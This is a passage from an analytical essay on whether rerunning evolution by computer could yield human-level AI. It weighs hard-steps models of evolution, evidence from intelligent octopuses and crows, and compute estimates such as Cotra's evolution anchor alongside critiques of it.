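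The discussion about the evolution anchor concerns how much extra searching such luck represents. Besides comparisons with animals, Cotra had used the total computation done by evolution as a cautious, high estimate of what engineers might need. The opening poster objected that if evolution succeeds on only one planet in N, perhaps this estimate should be N times higher. A commenter replied that N separate searches are much less useful than one search that lasts N times as long. The poster agreed in general but was still worried because N has no upper limit in an infinite universe, so even a correction that grows slowly with N could be arbitrarily large.

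The same person then estimated the correction using a model of Hanson's in which intelligence requires several hard steps. A hard step is a necessary transition that is expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. If there are k of them, the chance of completing them all within a time T grows roughly as T^k while that chance is small. With ten hard steps, searching 100 times longer multiplies the chance by 100^10, or 10^20. A planet with one chance in 10^20 would then need only about 100 times as long to reach roughly even odds, which this person considered a fairly small correction. With a single hard step, it would need about 10^20 times as long.

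This estimate is encouraging if evolution's luck was spread over many steps, but barely so if it was concentrated in one improbable jump. The figure of 10^20 also comes from Hanson's very uncertain estimate of how far apart expanding civilisations are.

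## What the evolutionary record shows about difficulty

Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved among its own ancestors, but it may not find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life, or that its planet will stay habitable for another billion years. Observations like the last two can be evidence about premise 2′ even under SSA, which treats our existence alone as no evidence.

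### Clever animals outside the human line

When the same trait appears independently in separate lineages, biologists call it convergent evolution. Moravec used the octopus as an example in 1976, and Shulman and Bostrom add birds and elephants and give approximate dates for the last ancestor each shared with humans.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
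| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, passing on ways of using them, deceiving rivals to protect hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number, recognising themselves in a mirror |

Humans, octopuses and earthworms all descend from a tiny wormlike creature. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube.

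If evolving from a worm's nerves to learning and tool use took extraordinary luck, most civilisations would find that only their own lineage had done it. We find several lineages that did, so this evolution was probably not extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom add that the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could be hard, so ruling out some of those ways lowers that probability.

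The octopus is the strongest of these cases because its lineage split from ours earliest. Elephants are much weaker evidence because they inherited the same basic mammalian brain that we did.

### How birds and mammals built their brains

It is harder to tell whether birds evolved their intelligence independently of ours. Crows and people both use the pallium, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex in mammals, for complex thinking. If their common ancestor already had the relevant circuits, convergence would explain less of the crow's intelligence than it seems to. The journal Science published several studies of this question in February 2025.

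One team compared the sensory circuits of the pallium in chicks, geckos and mice. The researchers recorded when and where each neuron formed in the embryo, and measured which genes were active in individual cells. Neurons that do equivalent jobs in the adult animals formed at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. The researchers concluded that the circuits evolved convergently, according to Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025).

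*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the cell types of the chicken pallium and compares them with those of other species, including mice. The University of the Basque Country's *birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* describes the results of this project and another. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other cells, have changed little in hundreds of millions of years. Most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, evolved differently in each group. A few excitatory types, such as some in the hippocampus, are still similar across groups and are probably very old.

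These findings modestly support the evolutionary argument. Similar circuits evolved in two ways, so they do not depend on one exact sequence of developmental accidents. But the first study covered sensory circuits, which are some way from abstract reasoning, and both lineages started with the same inhibitory cells. The blog post *mammals and birds took different paths* (2025) also lists a paper whose title reports similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium, so the two paths were not completely separate.

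### Three explanations for a clever crow

Shulman lists three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Their intelligence and human-level intelligence may both be fairly easy to evolve. There may instead be a hard step between their abilities and ours. Or their wormlike common ancestor may, by great luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

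An inherited advantage of this last kind could be very hard to detect. Eyes evolved many times, with very different anatomy, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Something equally obscure in early nerve cells might have made later intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, so convergence cannot show how much luck their evolution required. Computer models of single neurons predict the behavior of real ones very well, which suggests that engineers are not missing much, though the models may still leave out something subtle.

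A clever animal may also have a kind of intelligence that does not generalize far. Chess programs beat every human player, but programmers cannot easily adapt the programs' methods to other tasks. If an octopus brain is similarly limited, we can infer little about human-level AI from how easily it evolved. Octopuses and crows can do a wide range of things, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

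No other species has reached the human level. If the last stage, from a crow's or a chimpanzee's abilities to ours, were easy, one might expect several species to have completed it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to do so may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, which Shulman and Bostrom say included all other hominids, and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Most civilisations would then be alone on their planet even if the last stage was easy. If so, our being alone is not evidence either way, and we have to look at evolutionary dates to judge how hard that stage was.

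### Carter's argument

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from dates that intelligent life is very rare. The Earth is about 5 billion years old, in round numbers, and the Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Carter thought it odd that these figures were so close, because evolution determined how long we took to appear, whereas nuclear physics determines how long the Sun will last. He considered three possibilities for the average time that intelligence would take to evolve if a planet stayed habitable indefinitely:

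- **Much shorter than the Sun's lifetime.** We should then have appeared early and found ourselves on a young planet.
- **About the same.** This would be a coincidence between two unrelated processes.
- **Much longer.** Most planets would never produce intelligence. On the few that did, it would have to appear before the star became too hot, and would probably appear fairly late.

Carter chose the last, since it predicts what we see. If he was right, premise 2′ is false.

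*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tests the assumption that unrelated timescales seldom coincide. For example, only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of a year. Across three such examples, the average rate of coincidence was 2.6%. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, so few of them could be close to any given value. The test supports Carter only if our uncertainty about how long evolution takes spans a similarly wide range. Someone with biological reasons to expect it to take billions of years would find the coincidence much less surprising.

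### Hanson's locks

Carter attributed the long average time to one or more hard steps. Hanson explained the consequences with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about the people who succeed.

In successful attempts, the two easiest locks take about their usual times. The 10-hour lock and the 100-hour lock each take about 0.24 hours on average, and about the same amount of time is left over at the end. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because the sample excludes anyone who took too long. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these times about how hard the hardest locks are, but we can learn something about how many hard locks there are, because more of them would leave less time at the end.

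The formula behind this is short. Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening each year. The chance that it happens within t years is then about λt. If n hard steps must happen in a fixed order, the chance that all of them happen within t years is about

λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

We divide by n! because the steps could fall in n! different orders, of which only one works. Now let T be the whole habitable period. To find the chance that a successful planet finished by time t, we divide the expression for t by the same expression for T. The rates and the n! cancel, leaving

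P(finished by t, given success within T) = (t/T)ⁿ

On successful planets, the hard steps are therefore scattered like n random points along the habitable period. On average, they divide it into n + 1 equal parts, so the last step comes n/(n + 1) of the way through. Hanson's *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the mathematician David Aldous extended the equal-spacing result to histories that could branch along many paths.

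Carter's figure of 10 billion years turned out to be too long for the Earth, because the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in somewhat more than a billion years. Hanson calculated that with 1.1 billion years left and seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would produce it as early as ours did. The formula gives the same figure. If 4.4 of 5.5 billion years have passed, t/T is 0.8, and 0.8⁷ is 0.21. The table shows the results for other numbers of steps.

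| Hard steps | Average point of completion | Chance of finishing in the first 80% of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Shulman and Bostrom take these dates to suggest fewer than eight hard steps. That limit is a little too precise, since an outcome with a 21% chance is not unusual, but a hundred hard steps would be almost impossible to reconcile with the time we have left. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter revised his estimate from one or two hard steps to between four and eight.

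These figures depend on complex life having about a billion years left. The average number of steps consistent with when humans appeared is the time elapsed divided by the time remaining, which is 4.4 billion years divided by 1.1 billion, or four. If some other disaster would have ended complex life within 100 million years, the same calculation would give more than forty steps.

Hanson's result also gives a reason not to measure difficulty by how long evolution took. Hannun (2021) suggested in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* that researchers might start a simulation of evolution from the first large multicellular organisms, partly because these took about 3.5 billion years to appear and humans followed fairly soon afterwards. If both stages included hard steps, the longer wait would not show that the earlier stage was harder.

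### Since the split from chimpanzees

The lineages of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since then. If there were seven hard steps and the last one completed human intelligence, we would find that one close to the present, because nobody could have asked the question before it happened. The other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them also fell in the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%.

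Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) argue in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that hard steps cluster towards the present if catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life. They suggest that the growth of complexity over the past 500 million years might include hard steps that others have overlooked. But that period is about eighty times as long as the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, so even considerable clustering need not put two hard steps after the split.

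This is good news for AI if human intelligence differs from a chimpanzee's in many separate ways, because nearly all of those differences must then have been easy to evolve. It is less reassuring if there was one decisive difference, because the model allows one hard step of any difficulty. That step could have been the lucky module described in *Computation complexity of AGI design*, appearing somewhere between chimpanzees and people.

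### Was our arrival delayed by oxygen?

The most detailed recent challenge to Carter is *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), published in Science Advances in February 2025. They examined the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between these events is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues accept that this regular spacing fits the hard-steps model, but they propose that there may have been no hard steps at all.

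When an evolutionary step seems to have happened only once, people usually infer that it was improbable. One of two other explanations that Mills and colleagues give is that the evidence of other occasions has disappeared. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ of photosynthesis, more than a billion years ago. The descendants of those cells include over 500,000 species of land plants. Then biologists recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, probably nobody would recognise this second occasion from fossils.

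The other explanation is that the first success prevents later ones, as Shulman and Bostrom suggested for human intelligence. The first organisms with a new ability may occupy the niche so fully that no rival can develop it, or change the environment so much that the ability could not evolve again. For instance, early life probably needed an atmosphere without oxygen, and its descendants added oxygen to it.

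Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the same change in the atmosphere. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so people could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason for such a delay.

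The formula's result depends heavily on the starting point. If the relevant period began 400 million years ago and will last another billion, we arrived 29% of the way through it. Arriving that early would be unremarkable if there had been one hard step since the start, but the probability is only 8% with two hard steps and 2% with three, so on this view most of animal evolution seems to have been easy.

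Carter had already pointed out in 2007 that living things produced the oxygen, so the long wait for it might itself have been a wait for a hard step. Mills and colleagues answer that once organisms could release oxygen, its build-up was probably a matter of time. They admit that the changes to the planet might have been improbable instead, and they do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

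*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two views. Watson agrees that the planet responded slowly to new forms of life: about half a billion years passed between the first release of oxygen and its build-up in the air, and over a billion between the first eukaryotes and the spread of large animals. After adding these delays to the model, he finds that two or three hard steps fit best. His main candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and, less certainly, the origin of eukaryotes, which appeared fairly soon after the oxygen.

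The physicist Paul Davies told Nautilus, in *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), that the case was "far from proven either way" and that the origin of life was the greatest unknown because nobody knows how it happened. Astronomers may be able to settle part of the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have plenty of oxygen. Watson expects astronomers to find signs of life only on planets that resemble the early Earth, before oxygen built up.

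Watson may be right that intelligent life is extremely rare, but his main candidates for the unlikely steps in its evolution are early ones in cell biology, which programmers do not have to repeat.

### Was language a discontinuity?

Carter's original candidates were the genetic code and what he called "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Many people would say this breakthrough was language. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave this idea its best-known form in 1995, when they ended their list of the major transitions in evolution with the change from primate societies to human societies with language. They defined a major transition mainly as a change in how living things store and transmit information.

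Szathmáry sees a discontinuity between animal communication and human language because most animal signals concern the animal's own immediate situation, while people can talk about absent or imaginary things, using words with conventional meanings and a complex syntax. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that such a threshold is difficult to cross because a code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so the two must develop together, along with some way of keeping them matched. They think the genetic code and symbolic language are the two great obstacles to a technological society, and object that the five steps Mills and colleagues examined do not explicitly include either.

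This gives a reason why language might be hard to evolve, but no estimate of how hard. Prokopenko and colleagues present the idea as a conjecture. If each new signal was useful to animals that already understood a few, selection could have built language gradually from a simple code.

Mills and colleagues suggest that most differences between species are differences of degree, citing comparative research that found precursors in other animals for all the higher cognitive abilities of humans. They also point out that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major transitions was never a list of improbable events. Later biologists narrowed the definition of a major transition to cases where separate organisms merge into a larger individual, as cells did in animals, which excludes language.

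The two sides are partly answering different questions. Language could have suddenly changed what our ancestors could do and still have been likely to evolve, just as water boils abruptly but predictably. Its large effects are therefore poor evidence that it was a hard step. The fact that only one living species has language is slightly better evidence, but extinction or competition could explain that too. Even if Neanderthals could talk, that would not settle the matter, because they might have inherited the ability from an ancestor they shared with us.

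The fossil and genetic dates are consistent with language having been a hard step, and so is the behaviour of crows and octopuses, which have no comparable language. Engineers, however, can give a machine a language that already exists, whereas our ancestors had to develop one.

### Luck that leaves no trace

The evidence from animal intelligence and the timing of evolutionary events counts most strongly against two possibilities. The first is that it was extremely difficult for crow-level intelligence to evolve from simple nervous systems. The second is that human intelligence required a long series of improbable steps, and that we don't see the failures on other planets because observers exist only where intelligence evolved. There could still have been a few hard steps, including one in our recent evolutionary past.

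Shulman and Bostrom describe another possibility that neither kind of evidence would reveal. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a million can lead to human-level intelligence. Whichever design appears first fills the niches and keeps out the others. Most planets would then be permanently stuck with a poor design. On the few with a good design, evolution would proceed without any unusual delay to show that something improbable had happened. Clever animals could also evolve repeatedly there, because they would all inherit the good design.

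AI researchers could also reach a dead end of this kind if they put all their effort into the first method that worked fairly well. But they can abandon that method and try another, provided they recognise that it has stopped improving, whereas an established species can stop a rival from evolving at all.

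## What rerunning evolution would cost

Even if evolution needed no extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, the evolutionary-algorithm version of the argument still depends on premise 3″, that people will soon have computers fast enough to repeat the relevant selection on a human timescale. Shulman and Bostrom examined this premise by estimating the computation needed to simulate the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. The estimate is crude, as they acknowledged, but each step is easy to check. One end of their published range seems to be a thousand times too low.

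### Neurons, years and operations

Testing candidates usually takes up most of an evolutionary algorithm's computing time. A fair test of a candidate mind would probably involve simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of animals.

The estimate of the number of neurons starts with insects. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Giving all 10^19 living insects as many neurons as a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons, and multiplying by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods brings the total to 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

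They then assumed that all 10^25 neurons were active for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To simulate a billion years in one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life did, which is equivalent to simulating 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons at normal speed.

The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how much detail the simulation includes. The table multiplies Shulman and Bostrom's per-neuron figures by 10^34. The last column multiplies the result by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year to give the total computation, which is more useful because it stays the same whether the computer takes one year or ten.

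| Model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Extremely simple neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Detailed neuron with many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom does not. At 10^31 FLOPS, the computer could perform only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes of simulated time. They may have reduced 10^34 by the three orders of magnitude that abstract models save, forgetting that those savings are relative to a model that uses 1,000 FLOPS per neuron.

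The slip affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion about 3″. The K computer ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, which would bring the K computer's successors to 10^31 FLOPS, exactly the printed minimum. Yet they wrote that a century of such growth would not be enough. With the corrected minimum of 10^34 they were right, since reaching it would take about 120 years. They thought that more machines, specialised chips or longer runs could add a few orders of magnitude, which might make the least demanding simulation possible within a century, though not one with simple neurons.

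### What engineers could leave out

Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, so an engineer would consider much of its work wasted. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste besides the energy that brains use and the long contest with parasites. One is that in a very dangerous environment, an animal that learns well may die before it benefits from what it learned. Selection for intelligence is then weak, so each improvement spreads slowly and delays later improvements that build on it. A programmer can avoid this by letting every candidate live long enough for its learning to be measured.

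Selection can also get stuck on a design that is better than every small variation of it but much worse than a very different one. A programmer who notices this can make the search explore more widely, or set tests that get harder in small steps. In nature, the same lethal mutations arise generation after generation, and the failure of one doesn't make similar ones less likely. A program could collect statistics on which changes tend to fail and stop trying them.

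Much of the selection on Earth may have gone into molecular evolution, some of which engineers can skip. For example, they have electricity, so they do not need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

Nobody knows how much this would save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that "the efficiency savings could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The next table shows how many years after 2012 a machine like the K computer would reach the necessary speed if growth continued at one order of magnitude every 6.7 years. The last column converts the remaining computation into thirty-year human lives, each with 10^11 neurons, at the same level of detail.

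| Savings | Abstract model | Simple neurons | Most detailed neurons | Human lives left to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 121 years | 141 years | 188 years | 3 × 10^21 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 87 years | 107 years | 154 years | 3 × 10^16 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 54 years | 74 years | 121 years | 3 × 10^11 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | None | None | 20 years | About four days of one life |

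The last column makes the largest savings hard to believe. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would have let the K computer finish the search in 2012 under either of the less demanding models, but the whole search would have to take less computation than simulating one person for a week. Engineers could manage that only by testing candidates without a lifelike simulation of a large brain, and then the computation required would no longer depend much on the number of neurons.

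Eliminating some of the listed waste would also save less computation than it seems to, because the estimate never included it. Most molecular evolution happened before there were any neurons to simulate. An embryo with a lethal mutation often dies before it has much of a brain, so preventing such mutations would hardly reduce the number of neurons to simulate. Selecting for intelligence and using shorter tests are more promising ways to save computation. Shulman and Bostrom thought it plausible that a good test could take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its natural lifespan.

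They did not estimate these savings but concluded that 3″ depends on them. The savings might need to total as much as thirty orders of magnitude.

### The evolution anchor

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy included the computation needed to rerun evolution in a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning software with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, the report treats computing power as a key bottleneck. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then when somebody could afford it.

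She based the requirement on six quantities from biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, one used the size of the genome, and three used neural networks about as large as a brain. The largest was the evolution anchor, the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review of criticisms, set out her calculation:

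10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a worm with a few hundred neurons. Cotra reasoned that today's seven billion people perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but that people did not exist for most of evolutionary history, when tiny animals were probably about as numerous as they are now.

Her result is close to the lowest total in the first table, 3 × 10^41, but partly by coincidence. If a nematode has 300 neurons, she counted about 3 × 10^23 neurons, some thirty times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom, and allowed about 30 FLOPS for each. The lowest total in the table uses their higher count at 1 FLOPS per neuron, so these differences roughly cancel. Both estimates would rise by orders of magnitude if each neuron were simulated in more detail.

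Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and reserved another 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. Her forecast put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay on the dispute that followed. The evolution anchor had little effect on the middle of this range. Alexander points out in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so removing them barely changes the forecast.

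### Bodies, surroundings and energy

Both estimates cover only what happens inside brains. Animals also needed bodies and an environment, which nature provided but a programmer would have to supply. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but the robots would have to operate in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom thought that important developments might then take millions of years to repeat.

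How much computation a simulated world would add depends on how many creatures can share it. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft might serve as a rough standard. The game needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS. Running one such world for a billion simulated years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a simulation like those used to study the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29, both negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP.

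But one copy of Minecraft cannot hold 10^21 worms. Giving each worm its own world of that quality would bring the total to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure. If the worms shared worlds, using as much compute for the surroundings as for the brains would only double Cotra's figure, and would provide a copy of Minecraft for every five-metre square of the Earth's surface. Each square would contain about fifty million worms, so whether this is enough depends on how much detail a worm's world needs. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to find the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve, and made little progress.

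At the other extreme, a blogger known as Meandering Moose suggested simulating every atom. The estimate assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second, for a total of 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one operation is far too few and the factor of a million is arbitrary. But most of those atoms probably had nothing to do with intelligence, and nobody has given a good reason why a simulation would need them.

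Ege Erdil, another forecaster, based his estimate on energy. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. Erdil used it to calculate the most computation that the 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight the Earth receives each year could support. He then reduced the figure substantially because real systems are much less efficient than the limit, life uses only a little of the sunlight, and one arithmetic operation takes many erasures. This gave about 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human brain, which gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, or of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10^40.

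These figures are close to Cotra's and have the advantage of starting from a measured quantity. They put an upper limit on the computing that living things could have done, but a simulation may need far more, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. For example, a falling leaf uses almost no energy, but a computer may need a great deal to calculate where it lands. An energy budget therefore cannot serve as an upper limit on the computing needed to rerun evolution.

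Two further requirements are harder to quantify. One is searching a wide enough range of designs. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's report, pointed out that evolution explored a much wider range than AI researchers had in 2020, including brains whose wiring changes during life. A program restricted to a narrower range might never find a working design. The other is making up for any luck evolution had on Earth. Erdil thought this would add at most six orders of magnitude, and nothing if the abilities that matter arose within the last ten million years.

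### Yudkowsky's objection

Corrections like these assume that the amount of computation evolution used is relevant to forecasting AI, which Yudkowsky (2021) denied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay is an imaginary conversation between Yudkowsky and several forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. A later character calculates that evolution took about 10^43 operations and concludes that human-level AI must be very far off.

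Yudkowsky compares this to arguing that a brain runs on 20 watts, so human-level AI will arrive when computers run on 20 watts. Two processes can reach the same result using quite different amounts of a resource. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but he writes that "we know almost nothing" about how much is needed at each level of knowledge, which is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

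He was confident only that a sufficiently knowledgeable builder could make a human-level mind using fewer operations than a brain. Neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once. A fast chip can imitate 1,000 simultaneous steps by doing them in sequence, but 1,000 slow processors cannot always imitate a long sequence. This is a good argument that some reduction in operations is possible. He also cited the energy neurons use to pump ions, which is about half a million times the physical minimum. This is weaker evidence, because a brain could waste energy on every operation and still use few operations.

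Alexander illustrated the objection by imagining a Victorian scientist who tries to predict space travel from the growth of ships, reasoning that a ship as large as the moon could reach it. The size of ships is easy to measure, but the scientist would not foresee the invention of the rocket.

Carl Shulman replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that computing power has played a special role in the history of AI. It had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and much of the progress in software was finding methods that suited the new hardware. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, doubted this, arguing that no amount of hardware would let the simple pattern-matching chatbots of the 1960s compete with a modern language model.

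Paul Christiano reported in the same discussion that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by much more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware contributed more to reaching the 1995 level. But the 1995 program could not have reached the 2015 level on any realistic amount of hardware, so software was decisive there. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the amount of computing required depends on knowledge, though it does not show that the amount is unpredictable.

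Events since then have supported Cotra on one point and Yudkowsky on another. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, progress up to 2026 was smooth and came largely from more computing power, as Cotra had assumed, with no change of method as drastic as Yudkowsky expected. But her date of about 2050 now looks much too late, as Yudkowsky had expected. Her main mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. So the growth of knowledge mattered a great deal, though people could measure it. None of this tested the evolution anchor, because AI developers never came near 10^41 FLOP.

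### When the figure is an upper bound

Defenders of the anchors mostly agree that the anchors do not show when human-level AI will arrive. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on timelines. The reasoning for the evolution anchor is that engineers should need no more computation than natural selection did, since they could always copy natural selection.

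10^41 FLOP is an upper bound only if engineers have a search that makes at least as much progress per operation as natural selection did, the neuron model includes everything that matters to intelligence, the figure accounts for the environment in which organisms evolved, and evolution succeeded without much luck. If any of these conditions fails, a rerun could take more FLOP, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Baum's failure to breed programs that could solve his block puzzle is a reason not to assume the first condition holds.

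Even a true upper bound may be of little use. The supercomputer Frontier, at 10^18 FLOPS, would take about 3 × 10^15 years to perform 10^41 FLOP. Nobody will build human-level AI this way soon, so the bound can affect a forecast only by making methods that need less computation seem more likely.

Some forecasters think the amount of computation needed to rerun evolution affects how soon we should expect human-level AI. Suppose 10^23 FLOP is too little for human-level AI, 10^41 is enough, and the true requirement is equally likely to fall in any of the 18 orders of magnitude between them. Each tenfold increase in computing power then has about a 6% chance of being the one that succeeds. If the upper bound were 10^60, the chance would fall to about 3%. By this reasoning, a lower estimate for evolution should make people expect human-level AI sooner.

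The weak point is the assumption that the requirement is spread evenly. Guessing the 20-letter word all at once took about 2 × 10^28 guesses, but finding it takes fewer than a hundred rounds on average if correct letters stay in place. The larger number is a valid upper bound on the smaller, but someone who knew only the larger number would have had no reason to expect so few rounds, and would not have been much better informed if the word had been twice as long. If engineers use a fundamentally different method from evolution, its 10^41 FLOP may likewise be a valid upper bound that gives little indication of how much computation they need.

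The bound is therefore most useful against people who think no feasible amount of computation could ever produce a mind, because it gives them a finite figure to dispute. People who already expect engineers to find a method much better than blind search can learn little from it about when that will happen.

### Attempts at digital evolution

We can also judge 3″ by what evolutionary programs have done so far. One of the clearest experiments used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave extra processing time to programs that could perform logical operations on numbers. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded it alone.

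This supports Legg's proposal to score programs on tests that reward each small gain. It also shows how much the result can depend on the experimenter's choice of rewards. The most complex operation only checked whether two numbers matched digit by digit, which is far from intelligence.

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the field and found that nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention. After considering several explanations, he concluded that the problem takes too much computation for the methods in use. These failures fit the estimates above, since no experiment has had more than a tiny fraction of evolution's resources. For the same reason, they cannot show that the search would fail with enough resources.

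Hannun suspected that evolutionary algorithms were also at fault. Machine-learning researchers had used them for decades to tune the structure and settings of neural networks, with mixed results, and most still preferred to do this by hand or with simpler automatic methods. In most evolutionary algorithms, the programmer fixes how a candidate's "genes" describe it, how it reproduces and how it is scored, whereas in nature all three changed as life evolved. DNA, for example, directs the growth of a brain rather than listing its connections one by one. Researchers who gave artificial networks a similarly indirect description solved harder problems much faster.

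Hannun proposed letting the algorithm evolve these parts too, but starting with creatures that can already reproduce. Starting from something simpler would require fewer assumptions but waste more computation on uninteresting behaviour. The programmer might even have trouble telling when evolution had begun.

Since 2025, the most successful evolutionary programs have replaced random mutation with a language model. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a person supplies a working program and an automatic way to score it. The company's Gemini models generate changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the better ones become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires. It also found a better way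 to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

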